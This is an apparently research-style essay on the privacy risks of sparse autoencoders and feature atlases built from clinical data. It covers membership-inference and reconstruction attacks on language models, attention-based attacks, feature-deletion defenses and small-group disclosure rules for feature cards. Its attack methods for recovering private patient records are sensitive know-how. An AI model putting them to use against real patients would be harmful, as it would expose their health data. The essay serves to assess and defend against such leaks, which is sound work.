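In principle, an attacker with an accurate enough membership test could find training records without starting from a suspected one, by testing every possible record and keeping those that pass. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, worked out how accurate the test would have to be.

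Their theorem concerns a training set of $n$ records, drawn at random from a list of $n^2/\delta$ candidates that the attacker holds. Here $\delta$ is a small number that controls the chance of failure, unrelated to its earlier uses. The list must be this long so that the same candidate rarely enters the training set twice. Suppose the membership test detects at least a fraction $q$ of the training records, with $\delta$ much smaller than $q$, and its false-positive rate is of the order of $\delta^2/n^2$. Then testing the entire list produces, on average,

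$$\frac{n^2}{\delta} \times \frac{\delta^2}{n^2} = \delta$$

false positives, up to a constant factor. With high probability the attacker ends up with nothing but real training records, and the expected number of them is of the order of $nq$.

With 1,000 training records and $\delta = 0.01$, the list has 100 million candidates and the false-positive rate must be around one in ten billion. A test that detected 14% of members at that rate would let the attacker recover about 140 records with almost no false positives. EZ-MIA detected 14% at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, which on the same list would produce about 100,000 false positives alongside the 140 real records.

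The other assumptions are also strong. The attacker designs the data distribution, tailors it to the learning method, and knows the parameter that generated the data. Levi and Dagan extend the result to lists too long to search one by one, but only for a particular estimation problem and for data whose special structure lets the attacker work out one candidate per category. They call their results worst-case statements, which do not imply that any particular model is vulnerable. Still, the results show that membership inference and reconstruction are not entirely separate risks, and that an attack that is too inaccurate for reconstruction today could become more dangerous as its false-positive rate falls.

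Testing every candidate is more practical when the list is short. Suppose someone has a patient's note with the diagnosis blacked out and knows that it must be one of 50 conditions. They could fill the gap with each one and choose the version with the highest membership score. But the 50 versions would be nearly identical, so if the original was in the training set, many of the false ones might also score highly. The false-positive rates for EZ-MIA come from ordinary passages outside the training set, so they don't measure how often the true diagnosis would score highest.

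## What a sparse autoencoder retains of training records

The attacks described so far query the model. A hospital that has already decided whether to release its model still needs to know what privacy risk publishing an SAE would add. An SAE file contains numerical weights and no text, so nobody can read a patient's note in it directly. Researchers have barely tested whether anyone can use those weights to learn about individual patients. They have done more work on using SAEs to remove private information from a model, with discouraging results.

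### Two routes into the dictionary

A record could reach the SAE's dictionary through the model. If the model has memorized a patient's note, certain texts will produce activations that carry details of that note, and an SAE trained on those activations might devote a feature to them. This could happen even if the SAE's training text is public, but only if that text triggers such activations. Public medical abstracts would rarely contain a patient's name, date of birth and appointment date, the details that worked so well as triggers on the family practice model.

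The other route is to train the SAE on the notes themselves. Every note then influences the SAE's weights directly, even if the model has memorized nothing.

A note's influence on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends largely on how often the note appears in training. Training reduces the error across all tokens, so a feature usually has to be useful on many of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, trained SAEs on 50,000 synthetic clinical notes. The larger SAEs had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active on any token, so the average feature was active on about one token in 1,000, or about 320,000 of the 328 million training tokens. A 500-token note processed once could supply at most 500 of those, so it could hardly influence what the average feature represents.

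But 50,000 notes is a small collection. If the notes averaged 300 tokens, training went through each of them about 22 times. At that rate, in a real collection of the same size, a 100-token paragraph that a doctor had pasted into 14 of a patient's notes would account for about 30,000 training tokens. That is a tenth of the number the average feature fires on, and many features fire far less often than average, so the paragraph could plausibly get its own feature.

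To interpret such a feature, an attacker would also need the model. They could multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to get a list of the words the feature promotes, which feature cards often include. A list that combined a rare surname with a diagnosis would be a disclosure, but there seems to be no published case of one.

### An attack nobody has published

No one seems to have published a membership test against an SAE's weights either. The closest work may be an attack on principal component analysis, an older method that also summarizes data as a set of directions. *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage* (2024) cites such an attack by Zari and colleagues from 2022.

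To test whether an SAE was trained on a particular note, an attacker might run the note through the model, pass the activations through the SAE and measure the reconstruction error. An SAE trained on that note should reconstruct its activations slightly better than an SAE trained on other notes. Some notes are easier to reconstruct than others, so the attacker would compare the error with that of a reference SAE trained on public text, much as EZ-MIA compares a fine-tuned model with the original.

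*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce different concepts. An attacker who finds an odd feature therefore can't assume that a particular record put it there. This instability makes an attack noisier, but it doesn't replace differential privacy, because nobody has calibrated the randomness to hide a patient's contribution. An attacker could also train many reference SAEs and average out much of the noise.

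A hospital could run a cleaner version of the test by training a few dozen SAEs, each on a random half of its patients' records, and checking whether the reconstruction errors can be used to tell which half a patient was in. The hardware requirements are modest, since Lee and colleagues ran all their experiments, including training nine SAEs, on a single consumer graphics card. Until somebody runs such a test, the claims that SAE weights leak membership and that they are safe are both plausible but undemonstrated.

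### What differentially private training would cover

In principle, a publisher could avoid the uncertainty by training the SAE with differential privacy. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) outlines the standard method, DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. At each step, DP-SGD calculates how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change longer than a limit $C$, which caps any one record's influence. It then adds the changes together and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate to hide the influence that remains.

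This protects the records used to train the SAE, but not those used to train the model. Let $D_{\text{model}}$ be the notes behind the model, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $D_{\text{SAE}}$ the texts behind the SAE. DP training of the SAE, written $\mathcal{A}$, guarantees that

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\theta, D_{\text{SAE}}) \in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\theta, D'_{\text{SAE}}) \in Q] + \delta$$

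when $D_{\text{SAE}}$ and $D'_{\text{SAE}}$ differ in one record. The weights $\theta$ are the same on both sides. Removing a patient from $D_{\text{model}}$ would change $\theta$, and with it the activations of every text in $D_{\text{SAE}}$. For the SAE, this is like replacing all its training records at once. The DP bound for $k$ changed records grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so with 50,000 texts and $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $e^{50{,}000}$, which limits nothing.

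Suppose a model has memorized a patient's diagnosis, and its activations carry that diagnosis whenever a common phrase appears. If thousands of the SAE's training texts contain the phrase, the SAE can still learn a feature for the diagnosis even with DP training, because the feature doesn't depend on any single text. Similarly, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that DP-SGD protects a model's training set, but not new data that someone later runs through the model to get its predictions explained.

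Protecting the notes used to train the model requires training the model itself with DP. This is feasible for language models. Google has released VaultGemma, which it calls "the world's most capable differentially private LLM", according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). A hospital would more likely apply DP only while fine-tuning. The guarantee would then cover only the private fine-tuning set, as in *An Optimization Framework for Differentially Private Sparse Fine-Tuning* (2025). If the same patients' notes are used to train both the model and the SAE, both need DP training, and the privacy losses add up, so an $\varepsilon$ of 3 for the model and 2 for the SAE gives a combined $\varepsilon$ of 5.

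SAE training can also protect tokens when it should protect patients. Its batches consist of tokens, so DP-SGD applied without adjustment would limit the influence of each token. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per token, a patient with 14 notes of 500 tokens each (7,000 tokens) has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 70$. The procedure has to group tokens by patient before applying the limit. Common training tricks may also need changes to preserve privacy. Lee and colleagues used an additional loss term to revive features that had been inactive for 1,000 steps. The count of inactive steps comes directly from the training activations, so a private version would have to add noise to the count or do without it.

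No SAE trained with DP appears to have been published, so we don't know how much DP would degrade one. The added noise would probably erase features that depend on a handful of patients, including some that a researcher studying a rare disease would want. Training the underlying model with DP may also make it harder to explain. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites experiments by Saifullah and colleagues, who found that explanations became much less faithful across many types of model when the models were trained with DP-SGD.

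### Membership evidence in the residual

An SAE reproduces most of an activation. Many privacy and safety methods edit its features, so they can only affect information that the features capture. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) tests whether the features preserve the evidence that a document was used to fine-tune a model. It splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, and trains a separate membership detector on each part.

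In controlled experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, detectors worked less well on the reconstruction than on the original activations. Detectors trained on the residual recovered much of the lost signal. Detectors also worked better on the residual than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, which covered six architecture families.

The researchers also checked whether the detectors were picking up some other difference between the two sets of texts. They tested the length of the activation vector, the length of the text and the words in it. The test on words used a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but not their order and doesn't involve the model. They also shuffled the membership labels to see what scores would arise by chance. Neither these factors nor chance explained the results.

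*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports a reassuring bag-of-words check on five collections of text used with a fine-tuned Pythia model. The bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, while a simple attack based on the model's prediction error scored between 0.65 and 0.73. The words alone barely distinguished training texts from other texts, so the attack must have used information from the model.

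It may seem odd that so much evidence could survive in the part an SAE throws away. The SAEs that Lee and colleagues trained explain over 98.8% of the variance in activations, which leaves a residual of at most 1.2%. But a membership signal can be much smaller than that. Explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2},$$

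where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. Suppose the total variance is 1,000 units, and activations have three unrelated parts. The topic and grammar of the text account for 988 units and miscellaneous detail for 11. The last unit comes from a single direction, along which the activation is $+1$ for texts in the fine-tuning set and $-1$ for an equal number of other texts.

Suppose the SAE reproduces the 988 units perfectly and drops the rest. Its explained variance is 98.8%, but all of the membership information is in the residual and none is in the reconstruction. Anyone who measures the residual along the right direction gets $+1$ or $-1$ and identifies every member. If one unit of the miscellaneous detail also fell along that direction as normally distributed noise, the detector would still have an AUROC of 0.92. The signal makes up 0.1% of the variance in the activation but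 about 8% of the variance in the residual.

Training rewards an SAE little for keeping such a signal, because representing it would remove at most one unit of error in 1,000 and use one of the few features that can be active on each token. The reconstruction could still contain the signal, as it evidently did in part in the Pythia experiments. The calculation shows only that the signal could be lost completely even when explained variance is high.

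Averages can also hide poor reconstruction at the tokens that matter most. Lee and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation, separately for tokens that were part of a name, patient ID, phone number or email address. In six of their nine SAEs, the error was smaller on these tokens than on text in general. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, however, the error was 39% on these tokens and 10% overall. The SAE therefore missed around 15% of the squared length on these tokens, compared with about 1% overall.

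Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning adds something that an SAE trained on the original model could not have learned. Prasanth (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, isolates this addition by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's. For a LoRA adapter, the difference is $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are the small matrices learned in fine-tuning. Any part of this difference that the original SAE's features can't express goes into the residual. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, however, argue in *Feature Drift* that the original features stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate differently. This would explain why the reconstruction weakened detection without eliminating it.

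A bigger dictionary might not solve the problem. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that a nonlinear part of the SAE error contains fewer unlearned features, and that SAEs trained on it perform worse. This part of the error also affects the model's predictions, so a publisher can't dismiss it as noise.

None of this shows that an SAE's weights reveal whether a text was in the training data. To compute a residual, an attacker needs the model, the SAE and the suspected text, and anyone with the model and the text can already compute the full activation. The residual is derived from that activation, so it can't contain any membership information that the activation lacks. At most, an SAE might act as a filter that makes a faint signal easier to find, and the Pythia results don't show even that, since the residual recovered only part of what the reconstruction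 had lost. The leak comes from the fine-tuned model. The SAE matters because someone might rely on it for protection, for instance by deleting sensitive features and assuming that this removes the evidence.

### Membership evidence in attention patterns

Other internal signals may carry membership information, including some that an SAE on a single layer doesn't cover. In a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun et al., 2026) starts from the hypothesis that these attention patterns are sharper and more consistent for text that was in the training set. It measures how the patterns change from one layer to the next, and how they respond to deleting tokens, replacing them or adding an unrelated passage in front. A small neural network then learns to separate members from non-members using these measurements. The attack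 requires full access to the model.

In the headline results, on 32-token passages from WikiMIA, a benchmark made from Wikipedia, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and identified 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. WikiMIA takes its members from older pages and its non-members from pages about recent events. A trained classifier could therefore learn to recognize the period instead of membership, and most of the attacks in the comparison did not train a classifier.

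Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, a benchmark made from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. The table gives AUROCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The perplexity attack checks only how well the model predicts the text.

| Type of text | Perplexity attack | AttenMIA, with altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.70 | 0.97 |
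| Computer code | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The result for code looks too good. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work in which perplexity-type attacks barely beat chance on Pythia's training data, probably because the dataset was huge and the model was trained on it roughly once. An AUROC of 0.88 for such a simple attack suggests that the code samples inside and outside the training set differ in some obvious way, which AttenMIA could also exploit. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tries to correct for this on MIMIR by training a classifier to estimate, from each text's words alone, how likely it is to be a member. The AttenMIA experiments have no such control.

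Removing duplicates from training data normally reduces memorization, but AttenMIA's scores changed by no more than 0.03 on versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text. Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication is a poor defense. The small change could also mean that part of the score doesn't come from memorization.

The web page figures are more believable. On that data the perplexity attack found almost nothing, while the attention-based attack still reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71 across three sizes of Pythia. That would be a real leak, though a much smaller one than the headline result suggests. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) also bases a membership attack on attention patterns, combined with the activations themselves.

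Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better attack, however. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a model fine-tuned on math problems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, no better than on the original model, while an ordinary attack on the fine-tuned model's outputs reached 0.61. The paper suggests that its sample may have been too small for this kind of test, and more detailed measurements of individual tokens did reveal traces of membership.

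If attention carries such evidence, editing one layer's features is unlikely to remove it. Zaree and colleagues found information useful to the attack in every layer of a 24-layer Pythia model, and the attack worked best when it combined information from all the layers.

### Deleting features to stop leaks

Deleting sensitive features can still be useful if it prevents a model from printing private details. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PrivacyScalpel* on two models fine-tuned on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the energy company. They trained the SAE on about a billion tokens from the Pile, which includes Enron emails, so the SAE may have been trained on some of the same messages. They then ran 1,538 passages containing email addresses through the model and ranked the features by how active they were on the addresses. When the model is in use,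 the defense sets the highest-ranked features to zero and reconstructs the activation from the rest.

The leakage test used 13,200 prompts, made by combining 3,300 names with four templates such as "The email address of [NAME] is". With no features deleted, Gemma 2 2B gave the right address for 5.15% of them, or about 680. Deleting 100 of the SAE's 65,536 features reduced this to 3.72%, and deleting 2,000 reduced it to 0.01%, or about one prompt. The model's average score on three question-answering tests fell only from 58.5% to 58.1%.

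This result is impressive for a company that wants its chatbot to stop giving out email addresses, but less convincing as evidence that the model no longer contains them. The edit changes only the last token at each step, so the rest of the prompt, usually including most of the person's name, passes through the layer unchanged. All the leakage tests use the same four prompts. The deleted features were the most active ones on email addresses in general, so the model may have become bad at writing any email address. That effect wouldn't help much to protect a diagnosis, which has no fixed format. A clinical model that couldn't write "depression" would leak less about depressed patients but would be useless to their doctors.

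The question-answering tests may also miss a lot of damage. For comparison, Frikha and colleagues skipped the SAE and zeroed 2,000 of the 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B's activation at the last token, yet the average score fell by only 3.4 points. These tests therefore can't show that the SAE edit was precise.

### Comparing the chosen feature with random ones

Lee and colleagues tested whether such edits affect private information specifically. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on synthetic clinical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address, and examined three layers in each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of detail, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct detail on a small set of examples, then tested that feature on other examples.

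The control experiment pushed the activation equally hard in a random direction. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model and make every correct answer less likely, including the private one. If pushing along the chosen feature does no better than a random push, there is no reason to think the model stores the information there. A second control used 20 other directions from the same SAE, in case completely random directions were too disruptive for a fair comparison.

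The edit worked in 17 of the 36 cases by the usual standard, which is a reduction in log-probability of at least 0.3 per token. Only one case also passed both the comparison with random directions and a test of how highly the model ranked the correct tokens. The table shows the results for patients' names in four of the cases. More negative numbers mean stronger suppression.

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Random direction | Other SAE directions that worked better |
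|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |

Only the edit in layer 16 of Llama passed, although it had the smallest effect of the four. In Gemma's layer 20, the chosen feature was worse than every alternative. The damage to the models fits the same explanation. The Llama layer 16 edit changed accuracy on three medical and general knowledge tests by at most one point, whereas the Qwen and Gemma edits in the table lowered it by 12 to 34 points.

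In a follow-up experiment, the team instead selected features that were often active just before a private detail, but this didn't help. Of the 150 candidates tested where there was a measurable effect to explain, 146 had an effect within a factor of two of a random direction's.

The study is weaker evidence about memorized records than it first appears. According to its appendix, none of the names, numbers or addresses used in the evaluation appeared in the notes used for fine-tuning. The experiment therefore measured how well an edit stops a model from writing familiar kinds of personal detail, not how well it removes details the model had learned about particular patients. The team saw what it considers a strong sign of memorization for email addresses, but its software had built each address from the patient's name, so a model could have worked out much of the address.

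Lee and colleagues did not repeat PrivacyScalpel exactly. They suppressed one feature at a time and left the residual in place, whereas Frikha and colleagues deleted up to 2,000 features and discarded the residual at the token they edited. Lee and colleagues' results show that the evidence offered for such methods can't distinguish a precise edit from general damage, but they don't prove that PrivacyScalpel's deletions were unspecific.

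### Why a less probable secret is still there

Even a precise reduction in probability may not change what a model writes. Suppose the correct next token of a patient's surname has a probability of 60%, and an edit reduces it to 20%. The log-probability falls by 1.1, which would easily count as a success. But if no other token has a probability above 5%, the correct token is still the most probable, and a model that always picks the most probable token would write the same name as before.

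This is why Lee and colleagues also looked at ranks. They take the rank of each correct token among all the tokens the model could write next, and add up the base-2 logarithms:

$$b_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{t} \log_2(\text{rank}_t).$$

If both tokens of a surname rank first, the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their ranks is zero. If an edit pushes them down to second and fourth place, the sum is $1 + 2 = 3$, and an attacker who tries combinations of the top-ranked tokens would need up to $2^3 = 8$ guesses.

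Token probability and rank sum can give conflicting results. In one of the 17 apparent successes, suppressing the chosen feature in Gemma's layer 31 made the tokens of patient IDs about 28% less probable on average. But the rank sum also fell by 0.56, which means the correct IDs had become easier to guess.

The one case that passed every test offers little protection. The rank sum for names increased by about 1.5, so an attacker would need roughly 2.8 times as many guesses. Someone typing prompts by hand would notice the difference, but a program could make the extra guesses in a fraction of a second. Lee and colleagues didn't run a full extraction attack, and they caution that their measures are not privacy guarantees.

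An attacker who has a list of candidates and can see the model's probabilities may be able to identify a real record without the model writing it out. Suppose the model gives a patient's real email address a probability of one in a thousand and a similar invented address one in a million. An edit that makes all email addresses 100 times less likely reduces these to one in 100,000 and one in 100 million. The real address is still 1,000 times more likely than the invented one, so the attacker can still pick it out.

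Blocking the exact wording doesn't fully protect memorized information either. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Ippolito and colleagues in which a filter stopped a model from ever reproducing its training text verbatim, but slightly altered prompts that asked for a change of style still extracted the information.

The edits also leave the model's weights unchanged, because they are extra steps that run while the model is in use. A company that hosts the model can apply them to every request, but anyone who downloads the weights can skip the edits.

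A stricter test would compare the edited model with one trained the same way but without the patient's record. If an attacker can't tell the two apart, the edit has removed what the model learned from that record. Neither Frikha and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues made this comparison, although fine-tuning a second copy of a small model without a few hundred chosen records would take little compute.

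## What feature labels and example displays disclose

The pages that explain an SAE's features often contain readable text, unlike its weights. A label may paraphrase a patient's record, an example may quote it, and a statistic may cover so few people that readers can identify them. Readers need no special attack to get this information because it is on the published pages.

### How private text gets into a label

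A labeling model usually receives the records that activate a feature most strongly, so if those records are private, the model processes private text before it writes a label.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, labeled features this way, using public CT and MRI scans. For each feature, they took the 20 images that activated it most, picked the five least alike, and gave them to MedGemma 27B, a medical model that reads images and text. The prompt also included facts about each image, such as the body part and the patient's demographics. To check the labels, they showed a second copy of MedGemma the same images with five candidate descriptions. It ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another.

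If a hospital used an outside company's model to label features with examples from its own records, those records would leave the hospital before it published anything. Redacting the finished labels wouldn't undo that. The hospital could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers.

The description may also be too specific. If all of a feature's top passages come from the notes of one beekeeper who caught hepatitis C from a transfusion abroad, a good labeling model might write "beekeeper with transfusion-related hepatitis C". A quality check like Wesp and colleagues' would probably score that label higher than "viral hepatitis", because it is easier to tell apart from the other candidates. A routine test of accuracy can therefore give higher scores to labels that contain identifying detail.

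Anthropic's Clio, a system that summarizes how people use the company's chatbot, faces a similar problem. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes Clio's safeguards. One language model extracts the gist of each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar conversations, another model summarizes each group, and an auditing model grades the summary from 1, for text with names or other direct identifiers, to 5, for general information only. A hospital could label features this way, although an auditing model might miss that a label mentioning a beekeeper identifies a patient if the town has only one. Researchers have begun to test such summaries for leaks in *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench* (2026). No one seems to have done the same for feature labels, but a hospital could add invented patients to its notes and search the labels for their details.

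Example displays can expose far more text than labels do. Lee and colleagues' larger SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 50,000 synthetic notes. If every feature had a card with 20 passages, the cards would show 655,360 passages, or about 13 for each note. Many would be repeats, because the same passage can be a top example for several features, but together the cards could still reproduce much of the collection. Readers could also join overlapping passages to reconstruct longer stretches of a note.

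### An atlas built from half a million medical histories

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) took a safer approach by giving the labeling model only aggregate statistics. Their atlas explains a small transformer that predicts missing diagnoses in medical histories. The data cover 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British health research database. Each history lists a diagnosis code only once, with the date the participant first received it.

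The team trained one SAE for each of the model's two layers. Each SAE has 4,096 dictionary entries, for a total of 8,192. Of these, 480 never fired, leaving 7,712 live features. The atlas excludes the 545 live features that fired fewer than 10 times and covers the remaining 7,167.

Software then compiled a card of aggregate statistics for each feature. One feature, for example, responds to acid reflux in people who also have gastritis or a similar inflammation. It fired in 19,291 participants, and 98.6% of its total activation fell on reflux diagnoses. People who also had the inflammation accounted for 99.6% of the activation, compared with the 31.2% expected from the ordinary overlap between the two conditions. Finally, gpt-oss-120b, an open model that the team ran locally, used the statistics on each card to write a short description and give a confidence rating.

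This kept the records away from outside companies and gave the labeling model no individual history to quote. The label can still reveal private information if the aggregates behind it do. If a card covers only one person, its averages are that person's details, and a model that summarizes them will describe that person.

The cards can also disclose things that neither network learned. The transformer received no genetic data, but the team linked each feature to as many as 50 genetic variants and calculated the average number of copies that the feature's patients carry. Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 how to tell from aggregate genetic data whether a person had contributed to it, as Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) note in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. Fifty variants on one card may be too few for that attack, but the atlas draws on a panel of 12,778. The cards also summarize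 the full cohort, and only 70% of participants were in the training set, so a card could expose someone whose record trained neither the model nor the SAE.

Antal and colleagues plan to release code and screened aggregates where UK Biobank's policy permits. They will withhold raw data, participants' timelines and identifiers, and the rows showing which features fired for each participant. Removing the activation strengths from those rows might not make them safe, because most of the leakage in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* came from the positions of the active units.

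### Counting positions and counting people

*TRAIL-UKB* promises in its abstract to provide cards only for selected features associated with treatment-resistant depression. Later, it promises cards for features with more than 100 activating positions, once they have passed further privacy checks. A position is one entry in one person's history. The longest history contains 115 diagnoses, so one participant alone could in principle put a feature over the threshold.

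If a feature fires at $n$ positions and the longest history has $L$ entries, the number of people behind it is at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{L} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 101 positions and histories of up to 115 entries, this guarantees only one person. To guarantee ten people, the threshold would have to be more than $9 \times 115 = 1{,}035$ positions.

Most features are probably far from this worst case. The data include only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, so a feature that responds to a single diagnosis can fire only once per participant, and its 101 positions come from 101 people. The largest family in the atlas is made up of 2,037 features that closely track particular events.

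Features that respond to a patient's wider history are riskier, and some in the atlas activate depending on the patient's other diagnoses rather than the current one. Suppose such a feature fires at every entry in the history of anyone with a certain rare disease. If four patients had the disease, with 26 entries each, the feature would fire at 104 positions. Antal and colleagues report no such case, but readers couldn't detect one from a count of positions, which doesn't show how many patients are involved.

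The threshold would be much weaker for clinical notes. If a patient's surname is two tokens long and appears four times in each of 14 notes, a feature for that surname fires at 112 positions, all concerning one person. Medical images have the same problem. Wesp and colleagues' 909,873 images came from only 1,844 scans, about 493 per scan. For one of their image models, the median feature at the most detailed level of the dictionary fired on 152 images, which could all have come from one scan.

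Counting people directly is safer, and Antal and colleagues did so in a table describing the patients in their depression study. Every group in the table contains at least 10 participants, and so does every complementary group, meaning the people left over when a group is subtracted from a total. The second condition matters because readers can work out a hidden count by subtraction. For example, the table divides 968 patients with treatment-resistant depression by period of birth into groups of 411, 490 and 67. If only the 67 were hidden, the total and the other two counts would still reveal it. Groups covering five or ten years of birth did not meet the 10-person minimum, so the team used 15-year groups.

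The complementary count also guards against disclosure when everyone in a group shares an attribute. Suppose a card covers 12 people with a rare disease and shows that all 12 have a diagnosis of alcohol dependence. Anyone who knows that a neighbor is among the 12 learns of that neighbor's diagnosis. The group passes a minimum of 10, but it fails the complementary count because nobody in it lacks the diagnosis. Neither count protects someone whose data are the only difference between two published versions of a card.

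Antal and colleagues don't give numerical limits for the further checks on the cards. The released cards may well meet the same minimum of 10 participants, but the 100-position threshold doesn't guarantee it. Once the promised code is public, it may show whether they do.

The activation rules on the cards need a separate count of the people each one matches. One rule, which describes a feature that fires on appendicitis at age 30 or younger, is harmless. But other rules can combine a diagnosis with sex, birth year, calendar date and previous illnesses, and the search accepted rules that matched as few as five positions. Such a combination could describe only a handful of people even if the feature fires on thousands.

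### When a few patients dominate

A feature may fire on enough people and still mostly describe one of them, because many of the statistics on the cards give more weight to stronger activations. Let $m_i$ be the sum of a feature's activation strengths over participant $i$'s history. The largest contributor's share is

$$s = \frac{\max_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Suppose a feature fires on 11 patients. One has a total activation of 90 and the other ten have 1 each, so the first patient accounts for 90% of the total. If that patient carries two copies of a genetic variant and the others average half a copy, the unweighted average is about 0.64 copies, but the average weighted by activation is 1.85. A reader who knew about the imbalance could guess that the first patient has two copies. A rule requiring at least 10 participants would not have blocked this card.

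Statistics offices have a similar problem when one company accounts for most of a region's sales. They often use a dominance rule, which bars them from publishing a total if the largest one or few contributors make up more than a set share of it.

Antal and colleagues calculate the share of activation that comes from the largest contributors. They also calculate a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes nearly everything. They use both measures to flag features but don't give a cutoff for withholding a card.

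The Gini coefficient is a poor privacy test by itself. If a feature fires equally strongly on only two people, both are badly exposed, but the coefficient is 0 when the calculation includes just those two. When the calculation includes all 502,383 participants, the coefficient is over 0.999, but a feature that fires equally on 1,000 people has nearly the same coefficient, 0.998. The largest contributor's share distinguishes the two cases clearly, since it is 50% for the first feature and 0.1% for the second. A publisher could combine a limit on that share with a minimum number of people.

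### Rare features and unstable features

Each of the 545 live features with fewer than 10 activations concerns at most nine participants. Some may be accidents of training with no clinical meaning, but withholding their cards is sensible because even a vague description of so few people can identify someone. Withholding the cards wouldn't be enough if the team also published the model and the SAE's weights, since anyone could then run invented histories through them and see which ones activate the rare features. Antal and colleagues' list of planned releases does not mention weights.

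A feature's layer affects what its card can disclose. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs at ten points in a model of coded hospital and outpatient records. At layer 0, the first point, 45.7% of features responded to a single type of token, such as one drug or one range of a lab result. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types. One layer 6 feature combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white blood cell count.

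A card for a single-token feature is much like an ordinary table about everyone with a given code, so the usual rules for small groups apply. But if the records include repeated events, the feature can fire at more positions than there are people. An intensive care patient tested four times a day for 26 days has 104 results, and a feature for that test could fire on all of them. The difference can be larger at deeper layers, because one patient may have many of the token types that activate a feature.

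Features also change when researchers retrain the SAE. Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21% of features recurred across three runs with different random starting points. Antal and colleagues matched features differently and found that, among features with at least 100 activations, 53% recurred in at least two of three runs and 36.8% in all three.

This instability gives patients little protection, because the statistics and examples on a card come from real people even if the feature never appears in another run. Publishing cards from several runs could increase the risk, because each run groups the same patients differently and gives readers more overlapping totals to compare. A publisher also has to repeat the privacy checks after every run, because the new features can differ greatly from those that passed last time.

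### Evidence from explanations of single predictions

There is much more research on leaks from tools that explain one prediction at a time. Many of these tools score how strongly each part of the input, such as a patient's age or a pixel in an image, influenced the model's answer. Shokri and colleagues were the first to study in depth whether those scores reveal whose data was in the training set.

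In their attack, someone submits a record, receives the scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, and calculates

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i - \bar{\phi})^2,$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average score. A low $V$ suggests membership. Training tends to make a model confident about its training records, so small changes to them hardly affect the answer and the scores stay close to zero. For example, scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 give $V = 0.02$, while scores of 2, −1 and −1 give $V = 6$. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would call only the first record a member.

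The attack worked on models trained on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. The hospital model was 98% accurate on its training data but only 52% on other data, a sign that it had memorized a lot. On a model trained on diabetic patients' records, which was 64% accurate on its training data and 61% on other data, the attack did no better than guessing. When attackers could already see the size of the model's error on a record, Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the explanation helped them further.

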